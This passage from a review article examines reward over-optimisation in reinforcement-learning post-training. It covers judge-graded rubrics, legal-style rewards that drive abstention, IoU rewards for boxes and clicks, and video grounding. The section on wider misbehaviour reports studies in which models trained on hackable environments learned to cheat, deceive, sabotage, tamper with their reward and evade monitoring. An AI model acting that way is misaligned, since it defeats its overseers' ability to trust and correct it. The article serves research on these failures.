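| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The top of the curve is fairly flat. The gold score is within about 6% of its maximum between *d* = 3 and *d* = 6, so stopping a little early or late lowers it only slightly. Training for much longer is riskier, because under the formula the score can fall below its starting point.

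Larger proxy models had a smaller *b*, while *a* stayed about the same. In the example, lowering *b* from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 4.5 to 10.3 and raises it from 1.79 to 3.09. More labelled data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely learned anything. A larger policy (6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion) started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

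Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but their gold scores were no higher. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because the policy's answers become less and less like those the proxy learned from.

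The formula is a fit to data, and it can't be right at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite. There is stronger evidence for a similar formula for a simpler method, which picks the best of *n* answers. That formula was chosen using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

The synthetic gold measure is a bigger limitation. The proxies were trained on the gold model's labels, so the experiment measures only how badly they imitate it. The curves leave out any further gap between the gold model and what people want. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture, so they may make the same mistakes, and the experiment would then understate the damage. A fixed rule such as IoU isn't learned from labels. It can still omit things that matter, but there is no particular reason to expect the resulting harm to follow the same curve.

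### Checklists and a cheap judge

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with a newer kind of reward. For open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, developers often write a checklist, or *rubric*, for each prompt. A language model acting as judge decides which items an answer satisfies, and the reward is the share of items satisfied, weighted by importance. The researchers trained Qwen models this way with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to a separate set of test questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an Anthropic model that costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

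On medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The proxy judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the judges grew from 29 points to as much as 44. On science questions, the gold score fell much more steeply, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Both judges graded the same answers, so the switch to unfamiliar questions alone can't explain why their scores moved in opposite directions.

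The proxy judge's mistakes were nearly all in the model's favour. At step 600 in the science run, the proxy judge accepted 43.4% of all checklist items when the gold judge rejected them, and the reverse happened for 0.1%. By then the answers were full of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them ran to the length limit. Checklists often include generic items such as "well-organized", and a template that satisfies one of these earns reward on every prompt whose checklist includes it.

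The proposed remedy is to leave out a random share of each checklist at every training step, so that a template aimed at one item earns nothing when that item is missing. All the answers to a prompt must be scored against the same shortened list, because GRPO compares them with one another.

| 8-billion-parameter model | Medical, gold score | Science, gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full checklist | 28.2% | 50.4% |
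| About 30% of items dropped | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of items dropped | 30.1% | 57.4% |

These are averages over steps 400 to 600. The peak scores hardly differed, so dropout mainly slows the decline without stopping it. With half the items dropped, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 for the full checklist. On medical questions, dropping 60% of the items was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few items were left to define a good answer.

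Dropping items at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two items state the same requirement and each is independently dropped half the time, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar items together, which removes both half the time, and reported further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Most of these results come from single training runs. In the one setting with repeats, a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, one run with half the checklist items dropped averaged 26.2% and another averaged 23.1%, compared with 23.2% with the full checklist. The 2-point medical gain in the table could therefore easily be luck. The science gains are more convincing, since all three model sizes improved at both dropout rates.

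The evidence for the decline itself is stronger. In all six runs with full checklists, the later average was 3 to 22 points below the peak. The smallest of these falls may be partly noise, because the highest of 30 noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. The gold judge is also a language model, so it may be biased. A constant bias couldn't make its scores fall while the cheap judge's rose, but a growing, undeserved penalty for templated answers could.

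### Rewarding the look of legal writing

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately used a reward that, unlike Yang and colleagues', was not meant to capture quality. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, whether or not its answer was right.

Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0%, which is chance level, to 7.2%, because the model had mostly stopped answering. The share of replies containing the final yes-or-no line it was told to give dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%. When the model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but it gave only about 35 answers after training. On a smaller test set, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, with only five answers after training. Neither result is strong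 evidence about whether the model's legal reasoning had changed.

Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, and they argue mathematically that never committing to an answer is an optimal response to such a reward. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a long, jargon-filled reply earns the same reward whether or not it ends with "Answer: Yes". The reward penalises brevity instead. A bare "Answer: Yes" would score about −1.1, while the average reward late in training was about 1.0.

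The paper also acknowledges a more mundane explanation, that the length limit may have cut off the answer, which had to come last. Replies were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward for length kept growing up to about 308 words, which would not fit. Average length rose from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show whether it had learned to avoid answering or had run out of space, but this hasn't yet been done, and only one model was trained.

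Either way, the model earned more reward while becoming nearly useless, because the reward interacted with a technical setting that nobody intended as part of the objective. The researchers propose measures of the divergence between proxy and true reward. They also suggest some simple fixes, such as asking for the answer first, stopping the length reward before the limit, and penalising replies that don't answer. Rewarding correct answers would help too, but by their estimate the bonus would have to exceed about 2 before a short correct answer could earn as much as a long evasive one.

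### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025. Researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat on the tasks, and it also began to deceive and to attempt sabotage, which the training had never directly rewarded.

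Sabotaging software takes skill, so a model that does it hasn't lost competence and might do as well as ever on a programming test. By contrast, anyone who read the summaries from the model trained on ROUGE could tell they were worse. Tests of behaviour can miss the problem too. After ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts, Anthropic's model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out longer tasks with software tools.

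The wording of the training prompts strongly affected whether the misbehaviour spread. Strict instructions not to cheat made the wider misbehaviour more likely. When the prompts presented the same tricks as acceptable, the model still learned them, but the misbehaviour didn't spread. So learning the tricks doesn't by itself explain the wider misbehaviour. One plausible explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission breaks the association.

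*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic's follow-up from August 2026, suggests that the effect can be narrower. Researchers trained a large model on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. But it behaved well in tests where nothing was clearly grading it, which looks more like the pursuit of reward by any available means than a general change of character. In a September assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour.

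A model trained to draw boxes seems unlikely to behave the same way. Anthropic's researchers deliberately gave their models tasks that could be cheated, and in the first study they supplied hints. A detector that pads its list of boxes exploits a flaw in its reward, but its training may not mark padding as cheating. A model that gets worse at reading while its boxes improve hasn't exploited a flaw. If the spread depends on an association with cheating, as the effect of the prompts suggests, training on IoU probably carries much less of this risk.

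## How can a model raise its overlap score and still locate things worse?

The overlap score, IoU, combines the accuracy of a box's position and size into one number, so a model can get worse at one and still score higher by improving at the other. This matters when the software that uses the box depends only on the one that got worse. A program that clicks a button, for example, needs a point inside the button and doesn't use its edges.

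### Oversized boxes lose less

Suppose the target is a square with sides of length 1, and the model draws a square around the same centre. If the model's square has sides of 1.2, it contains the target and the IoU is 1/1.44, or about 0.69. If it has sides of 0.8, it lies inside the target and the IoU is 0.64. Both squares miss every edge by 0.1, but the bigger one scores higher. The same is true for any error *h* in the side length between 0 and 1, because 1/(1 + *h*)² is greater than (1 − *h*)².

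IoU treats errors of equal proportion alike. A square with sides 1.25 times too long scores 0.64, and so does one with sides 1.25 times too short. The bigger box has an advantage only when the errors are equal in pixels, because the same number of pixels is a smaller proportion of a bigger box.

This bias is fairly weak by itself. Suppose the model can't control its box size exactly, so its side lengths spread evenly between *m* − *h* and *m* + *h*. The average IoU is highest when the smallest and largest boxes in that range score the same:

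$$(m-h)^2 = \frac{1}{(m+h)^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \sqrt{1+h^2}$$

If *h* is 0.2, the best average side is 1.02, and if *h* is 0.5, it is 1.12. Training on IoU would therefore push this model towards boxes whose sides are 2% or 12% too long, but no further. If boxes grow much more than that, there must be another cause.

### A higher score and a missed click

AI agents that operate computers have to find the right button or text field in a screenshot, a task called graphical user interface (GUI) grounding. In many systems the model outputs a box and the software clicks its centre.

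Suppose the correct button runs from 0 to 10 both horizontally and vertically, and the model gives two answers. The first is a 4 by 4 box in the middle of the button. It covers 16 of the button's 100 units of area, so its IoU is 0.16, and a click at its centre lands on the button. The second box runs from 0 to 22 horizontally and 0 to 10 vertically. It contains the whole button and has an area of 220, so its IoU is 100/220, or about 0.45. But its centre is at 11 horizontally, just outside the button, so a click there misses.

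If these two answers form a GRPO group, an IoU reward gives the small box an advantage of −1 and the wide box +1, so training makes the wide box more likely even though its click misses the button. A reward for clicking inside the button would reverse the signs.

A wide box can even score highest on average when a model can't reliably identify which of two buttons the user means. If a second button of the same size runs from 12 to 22, the wide box covers both buttons and scores 0.45 whichever one is correct. If the model instead picks one button and draws its box with an IoU of 0.8, it has to pick correctly more than 57% of the time to get a higher average. Below that, the wide box gets the higher average IoU reward, even though a click at its centre always lands in the gap between the buttons.

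Once a box's IoU is above 0.5, however, raising it further can't turn a good click into a bad one, because the centre of the box must lie inside the target. If the centre were outside, at least half of the box would be too, so the box would be at least twice as big as the overlap. The box and target together cover at least as much area as the box alone, so the IoU would be at most 0.5.

The same position error lowers IoU more for small targets. If a model draws a box of the right size but 3 pixels too far right and 3 pixels too low, the IoU is 0.89 for a 100×100-pixel button and 0.32 for a 10×10-pixel icon.

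### Opposite errors on screenshots

Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G1*, found that training on IoU can make clicks less accurate. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 900 examples, split equally among mobile, web and desktop interfaces. The model gave 8 answers per example, and they applied no KL penalty. They tracked the model's accuracy on ScreenSpot, a benchmark of screenshots, and counted a click as accurate if the centre of the predicted box fell inside the target.

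| Reward | Click accuracy | IoU | Box size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 if the centre is inside the target (a "hit"), otherwise 0 | Rose | Fell later in training | Shrank |
| IoU | Fell | Rose | Grew |

Zhou and colleagues describe the boxes from IoU training as significantly larger than the correct ones. The bias towards oversized boxes probably contributed, but wide boxes that cover several candidates would better explain a large increase. This could also explain why boxes shrank under the hit reward. That reward doesn't depend directly on size, but if the centres of wide boxes tend to miss, most hits in each group will be smaller boxes, and training will reinforce those.

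The researchers call both results reward hacking. Over-optimisation seems a better description, since the model trained on IoU made its boxes overlap the targets more without needing a trick. The plotted curves apparently come from one run per reward, so it is hard to tell how much of the change is noise.

Combining the hit and IoU rewards was not enough, because one of them could still dominate. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a third term:

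$$R_{\text{box}} = \frac{4}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{1}{1-e_i}}$$

Each *e* is the error in one edge of the box, as a share of the screen's width or height. With this term, click accuracy and IoU both improved, and the boxes came closer to the correct size.

Zhou and colleagues explain the term as a constraint on box size, but its effect on size must be small when the boxes are close to the target. On a screen of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the 4 by 4 box and the 22 by 10 box from the example both score 0.997. The term varies much more among complete misses. A box of the right size scores 0.89 if it is 200 pixels too far to one side and 0.75 if it is 400 pixels too far, whereas the hit and IoU rewards are 0 in both cases. The term may therefore have helped mainly by ranking misses that would otherwise have tied. A model trained only on this term failed to produce answers in the correct format.

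Zhou and colleagues trained the final model on about 17,000 examples, with weights of 1 for hits, 0.25 for IoU and 0.125 for the new term. It reached 90.3% on ScreenSpot, compared with 87.5% for InfiGUI-R1, a model of the same size trained on hits and IoU. They also removed the written reasoning before each answer and modified GRPO, so the difference can't be attributed to the new term alone.

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, compared rewards on a larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their own reward has two parts. The first is highest when the centres of the predicted box and the target match, and it falls smoothly with the distance between them, more slowly for bigger targets. The second measures how much a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the predicted box overlaps one fitted to the target. The table gives accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected version of the benchmark,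 and the score each reward would give the two boxes in the example.

| Reward | Accuracy after training | 4 by 4 box (hit) | 22 by 10 box (miss) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit | 87.4% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if IoU is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 85.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the two | 86.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth two-part reward | 93.3% | 1.69 | 1.30 |

The IoU reward here never gives credit for a missed click, because an IoU above 0.5 guarantees a hit. Its low result probably came from hard examples, where every answer scored 0 and the model learned nothing. The smooth reward avoids such ties and still gives the small box the higher score. Its overlap part alone would score the wide box higher, 0.82 against 0.69, and accuracy was lower when Tang and colleagues trained on that part alone (90.2%) than on the centre part alone (92.1%).

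A graded reward doesn't always make this much difference. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) found that graded rewards did about as well as a simple hit reward, and the model's developers kept the simple one. They had first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to locate controls, which may have left fewer complete misses for a graded reward to rank.

Some developers avoid the conflict by having the model output the click and the box separately, so that an oversized box no longer shifts the click. *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) rewards the click for landing inside the target and the box for its IoU. *GUI-C²* (2026) does much the same and uses the box only to help decide whether to refine the answer.

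### Listing everything

When a model has to find every object in a photograph, it can also draw the wrong number of boxes. Shen and colleagues had this problem with the detector that padded its lists under an mAP reward. Their training prompts asked for several kinds of object, including one to three that were usually absent from the photograph. The standard scoring software, written for a photo collection called COCO, skips any category with no true object in the image. Because the reward was computed one image at a time, a box labelled "bicycle" in a photograph with no bicycles did not lower it.

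Suppose a photograph certainly contains a dog, and the model assigns probability *p* to there also being a bicycle. Suppose too that the model can draw an accurate box around any object that is present.

| Answer | Average reward with mAP | Average reward with the length penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dog only | 1 − *p*/2 | 1 − *p*/2 |
| Dog and bicycle | 1 | 1/2 + *p*/2 |

Under plain mAP, adding the bicycle raises the expected reward however unlikely it is to be there. Shen and colleagues' length penalty, meant to fix padded lists, halves the reward if the bicycle isn't there, so adding it raises the expected reward only if it is more likely than not to be there.

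Duplicate boxes could also do little to lower average precision. Every predicted box had the same confidence score. If the software keeps tied boxes in the order the model listed them, wrong boxes that come after the model has found all the true objects don't reduce average precision.

Shen and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on the D³ dataset, in which full sentences describe the objects to find. They tested it on COCO photographs, leaving out categories with more than ten boxes, and on OVDEval, a harder benchmark whose score is designed to resist inflated average precision. The COCO prompt always listed all 80 categories, and false detections lowered the model's score.

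| Measure | Before training | SFT | mAP reward | mAP with length penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO, mAP | 14.2 | 18.5 | 11.8 | 21.1 |
| COCO, precision | 56.1 | 53.2 | 46.0 | 67.3 |
| COCO, recall | 33.8 | 39.4 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| OVDEval, overall | 25.5 | 26.5 | 21.7 | 31.0 |
| OVDEval, celebrities | 13.2 | 50.4 | 10.5 | 55.0 |
| OVDEval, position | 47.9 | 33.7 | 39.6 | 42.9 |
| OVDEval, material | 11.6 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 9.7 |
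| OVDEval, negation | 38.7 | 34.4 | 34.9 | 37.7 |

Training with mAP as the reward lowered mAP on the test. Precision dropped by 10 points and recall didn't improve, so the extra boxes didn't cover any more objects. The last two columns use the same data but different rewards, so the reward most likely caused the 9-point difference between them. A reward based on average precision at a single IoU threshold of 0.5 gave a similarly poor result, 11.4.

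These detection runs had no KL penalty. Shen and colleagues found that padding was worst in runs without one, but replies were too long whenever they used average precision without the length penalty. With the length penalty, the model began to reason about which objects were present before drawing boxes.

Even the repaired model got worse at finding objects described by their position, with its score falling from 47.9 to 42.9. Its scores for materials and negation (phrases such as "a person without a hat") also fell slightly, while a large gain on celebrities helped raise the overall score. SFT lowered all three declining scores further, so the length-penalised reward is probably not the main reason for the declines, though the training data may be. In larger models, training with the length penalty lowered the position score by 1.1 points at 7 billion parameters and raised it by 2.8 at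 32 billion.

The choice of training data also mattered. When Shen and colleagues trained the small model on COCO instead of D³, it scored 12.6 mAP on COCO and 24.5 on OVDEval, both below the untrained model's scores. They appear to have used the length penalty here too. If so, fixing the reward was not enough to make training improve the model. They suggest that COCO's one-word categories, such as "car", gave the model too little to reason about, but they didn't test this explanation.

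The length penalty also penalises extra boxes but adds nothing to the penalty mAP already applies for missing ones. Shen and colleagues think the length penalty makes models more cautious. In the 32-billion-parameter model, precision rose from 57.3 to 74.0, while recall rose only from 47.6 to 48.7.

Su, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PointRL*, took the opposite approach for a model that marks each object with a point. Their reward includes a factor for the number of points, which falls faster when points are missing than when there are too many:

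| Points given for 3 objects | Factor in *PointRL* | Shen and colleagues' length penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The *PointRL* reward also matches each point to at most one object, so repeated points on the same object earn nothing extra. A near miss earns partial credit, but always less than a hit. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 60.7% of counting questions correctly on a pointing benchmark, up from 47.5%. Su and colleagues tested one saved version of the model and didn't isolate the count factor, so it is unclear how much that factor contributed.

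### The case for IoU

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, argues that IoU is unusually hard to game because the proxy is practically the goal. On this view, a model can't increase its overlap with the correct box without locating the object better. The software still has to reject malformed boxes, such as those whose right edge is left of their left edge, because a negative area would corrupt the score.

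Verma trained a model with an IoU reward on RefCOCO, a set of photographs with phrases that each refer to one object. Average IoU rose from 0.321 to 0.881 by step 44, then fell to 0.790 by step 84. The drop isn't over-optimisation, because the reward itself fell. Verma reported no measure other than IoU, so the results don't show whether the model got worse in some way that IoU doesn't measure.

The argument still holds for accurate boxes. If the average IoU is 0.881, at most 24% of the boxes can have an IoU of 0.5 or less. At least 76% must therefore have an IoU above 0.5, which puts their centres inside the target. The starting average of 0.321 gives no such guarantee. Zhou and colleagues' results on screenshots are compatible with this, because many on-screen controls are so small that a slight error puts the IoU below 0.5.

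The argument also doesn't apply to lists of boxes. Shen and colleagues' detector failed because of how mAP treats absent categories, and accurate boxes would not have fixed that.

### Errors that cancel out

A reward can also be wrong quite often and do little harm. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied the hit reward, which gives a click 1 if it lands inside the annotated box and 0 otherwise. On web pages, several elements often do the same thing. A product's picture and its title may both open the product page, but the annotation covers only one of them, so clicking the other gets a reward of 0.

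The researchers built a program that clicks about a thousand points on a page and records what each click does. They used it to create a second reward that also accepts equivalent elements. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model three times with each reward, on 1,589 examples from Gitea, a code-hosting application. In 313 of these examples, the target had at least one equivalent. The table gives average accuracy over the three runs.

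| Test | Before training | Annotated box only | Equivalents accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gitea, new page layouts | 78.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| An online shop not used in training | 91.0% | 89.6% | 89.7% |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 75.0% | 80.5% | 80.4% |
| Mind2Web (real web pages) | 83.7% | 86.5% | 86.7% |

Correcting the reward made almost no difference. Clicks on the unfamiliar shop got slightly worse with both the original and the corrected reward, so the missing equivalents don't explain that decline.

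When two links are equivalent, the choice of which one to annotate seems to follow no pattern that the model could learn, so the reward's errors push the model in different directions and largely cancel out. On 96 new examples with interchangeable elements, every trained model clicked a working element every time, but clicked the annotated one only 27% to 29% of the time. The untrained model already succeeded on 92% of these examples, so a better reward had little room to help.

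The errors of an IoU reward push the model in a consistent direction, so they don't cancel out like this. When the model is unsure which control is correct, a wide box keeps earning more reward than a guess, so every such example trains the model toward wide boxes. The same is true of absent categories under mAP, where adding a box sometimes raises the score and never lowers it.

Errors in the hit rule don't cancel out in testing either, because they always mark working clicks as wrong. Yuan and colleagues examined clicks that ScreenSpot-v2 had marked wrong for 11 models and judged that 6.4% of them would have worked, rising to 14.4% for those on web pages. Correcting for this raised the models' accuracy by 0.2 to 1.8 points.

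Their repeated runs also show that small differences can be unreliable. Training with the reward that accepted equivalents gave a ScreenSpot-v2 score 1.4 points higher in one pair of runs and 1.4 points lower in another, and both differences were statistically significant. The 1.6-point gap that Tang and colleagues found between the hit and IoU rewards on the same benchmark could therefore easily be due to chance, though the 5.9-point lead of their smooth reward over the hit reward probably isn't.

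Zhou and colleagues' finding that IoU training reduces click accuracy needs the same kind of repetition. A useful replication would train models on large and small controls separately, several times each. If the conflict comes from boxes with an IoU of 0.5 or less, click accuracy should fall mainly on small controls.

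## Does training on overlap cost the model other abilities?

Oversized boxes and padded lists are failures at the task the reward is meant to teach. A vision-language model also has to answer questions, read text and describe scenes, none of which an IoU reward measures. Training on it might weaken these abilities, or it might improve them, since finding the right part of an image helps with many other tasks. The most direct claim of harm comes from work on video.

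### Overlap in time

In video temporal grounding, a model receives a video and a phrase such as "a person closes the door", and replies with a start and end time. The reward is again IoU, computed on stretches of time instead of areas. If the door closes between 12 and 20 seconds and the model answers 14 to 24, the two stretches share 6 seconds and together cover 12, so the IoU is 0.5. Researchers usually report either the average IoU or the share of test phrases for which IoU exceeds 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

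*Time-R1* (2025) describes a Qwen model of the same name, trained on this task with GRPO. One reward multiplies IoU by two factors that shrink as the predicted start and end times move away from the correct ones. If an event fills a whole 30-second clip, an answer of 10 to 25 seconds has an IoU of 0.5, which this correction lowers to 0.28. A second reward is 1 if the model writes out its reasoning before answering and 0 otherwise. The IoU correction slightly lowered accuracy when used alone, but helped when combined with other changes to the training.

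This reward depends on actions only indirectly. Suppose a person opens a door from 8 to 12 seconds and closes it from 12 to 16. A model that answers 8 to 16 gets 0.5 for either phrase without telling opening from closing. As with a wide box over two buttons, this vague answer earns more on average unless the model picks the right action more than 62.5% of the time (assuming its correct picks reach an IoU of 0.8). So the reward encourages a model to learn verbs only if it already knows them fairly well.

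### Weaker on verbs

In *Invert4TVG*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) claim that training on overlap weakens a model's understanding of the actions themselves. They suspect that models find the right moment from surface cues, such as patterns of motion. In their example, Time-R1 has to find the moment when a person puts on clothes and fastens the buttons, and its written reasoning places the action at the point where a hand or arm touches the button.

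To measure understanding, they turned the task around. They gave the model the correct segment and tested whether it could recover the action:

| Test | What the model has to do | What counts as correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verb completion | Fill the gap in "Person [] the door" | The verb from the original phrase |
| Action recognition | Name the event with one verb | Any verb from the original phrase |
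| Video description | Describe what people did | A description containing the original verb |

Chen and colleagues compared the 3-billion-parameter Time-R1 with the Qwen model it started from. Time-R1 was better at grounding but worse at the verb tests, in which a program checks the verbs and accepts any tense. The paper shows the size of the loss only in a chart, so it is hard to say how serious it was.

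Their remedy adds the three verb tests to training. In 80% of steps, the model trains on grounding with the usual IoU and format rewards. In the other 20%, it trains on one of the verb tests, chosen at random, and gets a reward of 1 for the right verb. This needs no new annotation, and training still takes about 80 hours because the verb tests replace some of the grounding steps. The resulting model did better on both the verb tests and grounding. The table gives the share of answers above each IoU threshold on Charades-STA, a set of videos of people at home.

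| Model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-R1, 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 64.1% | 36.9% |
| With verb tasks, 3 billion | 80.8% | 69.0% | 44.0% |
| Time-R1, 7 billion | 82.8% | 72.2% | 50.1% |
| With verb tasks, 7 billion | 83.0% | 72.5% | 51.4% |

The smaller model gained a lot and the larger one hardly anything. With 3,720 test phrases, a 1.3-point difference could easily be chance.

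Grounding was best when verb tasks made up 20% of training, but at 60% to 80% it fell below the level reached with no verb tasks. So, at least when verb tasks take up a small share of training, learning to name events can make the model better at locating them, even though it practises locating them less. Using action recognition as the only verb task produced nearly the whole gain, with 43.8% of answers above 0.7.

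One plausible reason is that a model has to recognise a door closing before it can identify when the closing ends. Chen and colleagues show examples in which their model distinguishes opening from closing, or finds both of two consecutive actions. It still fails on words like "again", where it tends to return the first occurrence.

### Was the metric to blame?

Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimisation of the metric, but their comparison doesn't isolate that cause. They report the same score, 36.9%, for training without verb tasks and for Time-R1, so the two are apparently the same model. They also mark that model in their table as having used additional grounding datasets. A matched control would start from the same model and train on the same videos for the same number of steps.

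The model's size also makes it harder to tell how much of the loss came from reinforcement learning. For models with about 3 billion parameters, *Time-R1* recommends a round of SFT on a few worked examples first. If the tested model had this warm-up, the SFT may have caused some of the loss. *Time-R1* also reports that full SFT on grounding data made a 7-billion-parameter model worse at every task tested.

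A model's score on the verb tests can also fall because its writing habits changed, even if its understanding did not. A model that writes "shuts" when the annotator wrote "closes" gets 0. A long description is more likely than a short one to include the right verb, so a model that learned to write less would score lower. Training on thousands of prompts whose answer is a pair of times may also make a model worse at handling other kinds of request.

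Changing the prompt alone can greatly change a model's score. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets and Recipes for Video Temporal Grounding via Reinforcement Learning*, tested an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Charades-STA. Its average IoU was 46.1% with an ordinary prompt and 23.5% with one that told it to reason first. After SFT and reinforcement learning with the reasoning prompt, it scored 46.7%, which is about twice the untrained model's score with that prompt but only 0.6 points above its score with the ordinary one. Any claim that an ability fell after training also needs a check of which prompt was used for the untrained model.

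The remedy doesn't settle the cause either. It trains the model on the same tasks used to test it, so better scores on them may only reflect practice. The improvement in grounding is better evidence that the verb tasks are useful, but it could occur without an earlier loss, because the verb tasks show the model the correct segment together with its verb, and this extra teaching might help any model. An appendix to *Invert4TVG* presents a proof that mixed training is superior, but the theorem assumes that some model matches the grounding of the overlap-only model while also earning reward on verbs, which is most of what needs to be proved.

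I therefore read the paper as good evidence for mixing in verb tasks when training small models, but weak evidence that IoU itself does damage.

### Questions about video

*Time-R1* contains the most relevant evidence against a general loss. Its researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solely on about 2,500 grounding examples, then tested it on general questions about videos. Accuracy on the long videos in VideoMME, a broad question-answering benchmark, rose from 53.0% to 54.2%, while average IoU on ActivityNet, a grounding benchmark, rose from 16.3% to 29.2%. The paper also reports higher accuracy on other sets of video questions.

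The VideoMME gain is too small to count as an improvement. The long videos account for only some of the benchmark's 2,700 questions, and even with all 2,700, a score near 53% would have a standard error of about 1 point. There was no large loss, though, and one would have been visible.

This doesn't contradict the verb tests. The model was more than twice as big, and picking an answer from a list is easier than producing the exact verb an annotator used. *Time-R1* also froze the part of the model that processes video frames and updated only the language part, which limits the damage training could do.

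A later paper, *ArrowGEV* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), also found that general video understanding and reasoning improved along with grounding. However, its method also uses videos played backwards to teach the model about the direction of time, so the improvements may not have come from training on overlap.

### Harder phrases, but still boxes

For still images, the best-known result in favour of IoU training comes from Shen and colleagues' experiment on finding the object a phrase describes. The training phrases, from the RefCOCO family of datasets, describe objects only by position and appearance, while the phrases in the harder test, LISA-Grounding, require general knowledge. The table shows accuracy after 600 training steps.

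| Test | Before training | SFT | IoU reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RefCOCO | 88.7% | 88.7% | 90.6% |
| RefCOCO+ | 82.0% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| RefCOCOg | 86.1% | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| LISA-Grounding | 56.5% | 54.8% | 63.1% |

The biggest gain was on the test least like the training data, the opposite of what one would expect if the model had narrowed to its training task. Most of the gain came early. After 100 steps, accuracy on LISA-Grounding had risen by 5.3 points, while none of the three RefCOCO scores had moved by more than 0.7. The model probably learned to make better use of knowledge it already had, perhaps by reasoning before it answered, since it can hardly have become much better at drawing boxes in that time. The later checkpoints all scored between 61% and 63%, so the gain doesn't depend on which checkpoint is chosen, although it comes from a single run.

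However, the answer on LISA-Grounding is still a box, so a model could lose much of its ability to read a document or describe a scene and keep the same score. All of Shen and colleagues' other tests also measure localisation or detection, and Chen, Fan and colleagues tested their video model only on grounding. Of the four projects here that trained mainly on overlap and give detailed results, only *Time-R1* reports general question-answering scores from before and after training, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence.

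### Boxes and answers together

Developers can also reward accurate boxes and correct answers in the same training run. *iVGR* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen models that answer questions about images. The model writes two groups of answers to each question. In the first group, it must give boxes for the objects it mentions while reasoning, and it earns reward for the right format, a correct answer and accurate boxes. In the second, it reasons in words alone, and a score from a judge model replaces the box reward. The judge compares the reasoning with the best boxed reasoning found so far for that question.

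The box reward averages two quantities: how well the predicted boxes cover each true box, and how well each predicted box matches a true one. Leaving out an object lowers the first, and adding a wrong box lowers the second. If some predicted boxes are bad, repeating an accurate one would raise the second, so in principle a model could inflate this reward too.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 14 benchmarks before and after training. Scores rose in 38 of the 42 comparisons, stayed level in one and fell in three. The table shows the benchmarks least related to drawing boxes, along with all three declines.

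| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | Qwen3-VL, 32 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POPE (is an object present?) | 86.3 → 88.9 | 88.1 → 89.4 | 89.4 → 88.8 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 68.1 → 68.6 | 70.5 → 71.0 | 79.3 → 76.3 |
| CV-Bench 3D (depth and distance) | 73.6 → 81.1 | 93.5 → 91.0 | 92.8 → 93.8 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 86.4 → 88.5 | 83.2 → 87.6 | 85.0 → 90.4 |
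| AI2D (diagrams) | 83.6 → 85.0 | 80.4 → 85.5 | 84.5 → 88.7 |
| WeMath (mathematics) | 35.3 → 41.1 | 49.7 → 55.1 | 60.0 → 61.6 |
| MMMU (many subjects) | 54.4 → 55.2 | 58.0 → 59.8 | 67.7 → 67.7 |

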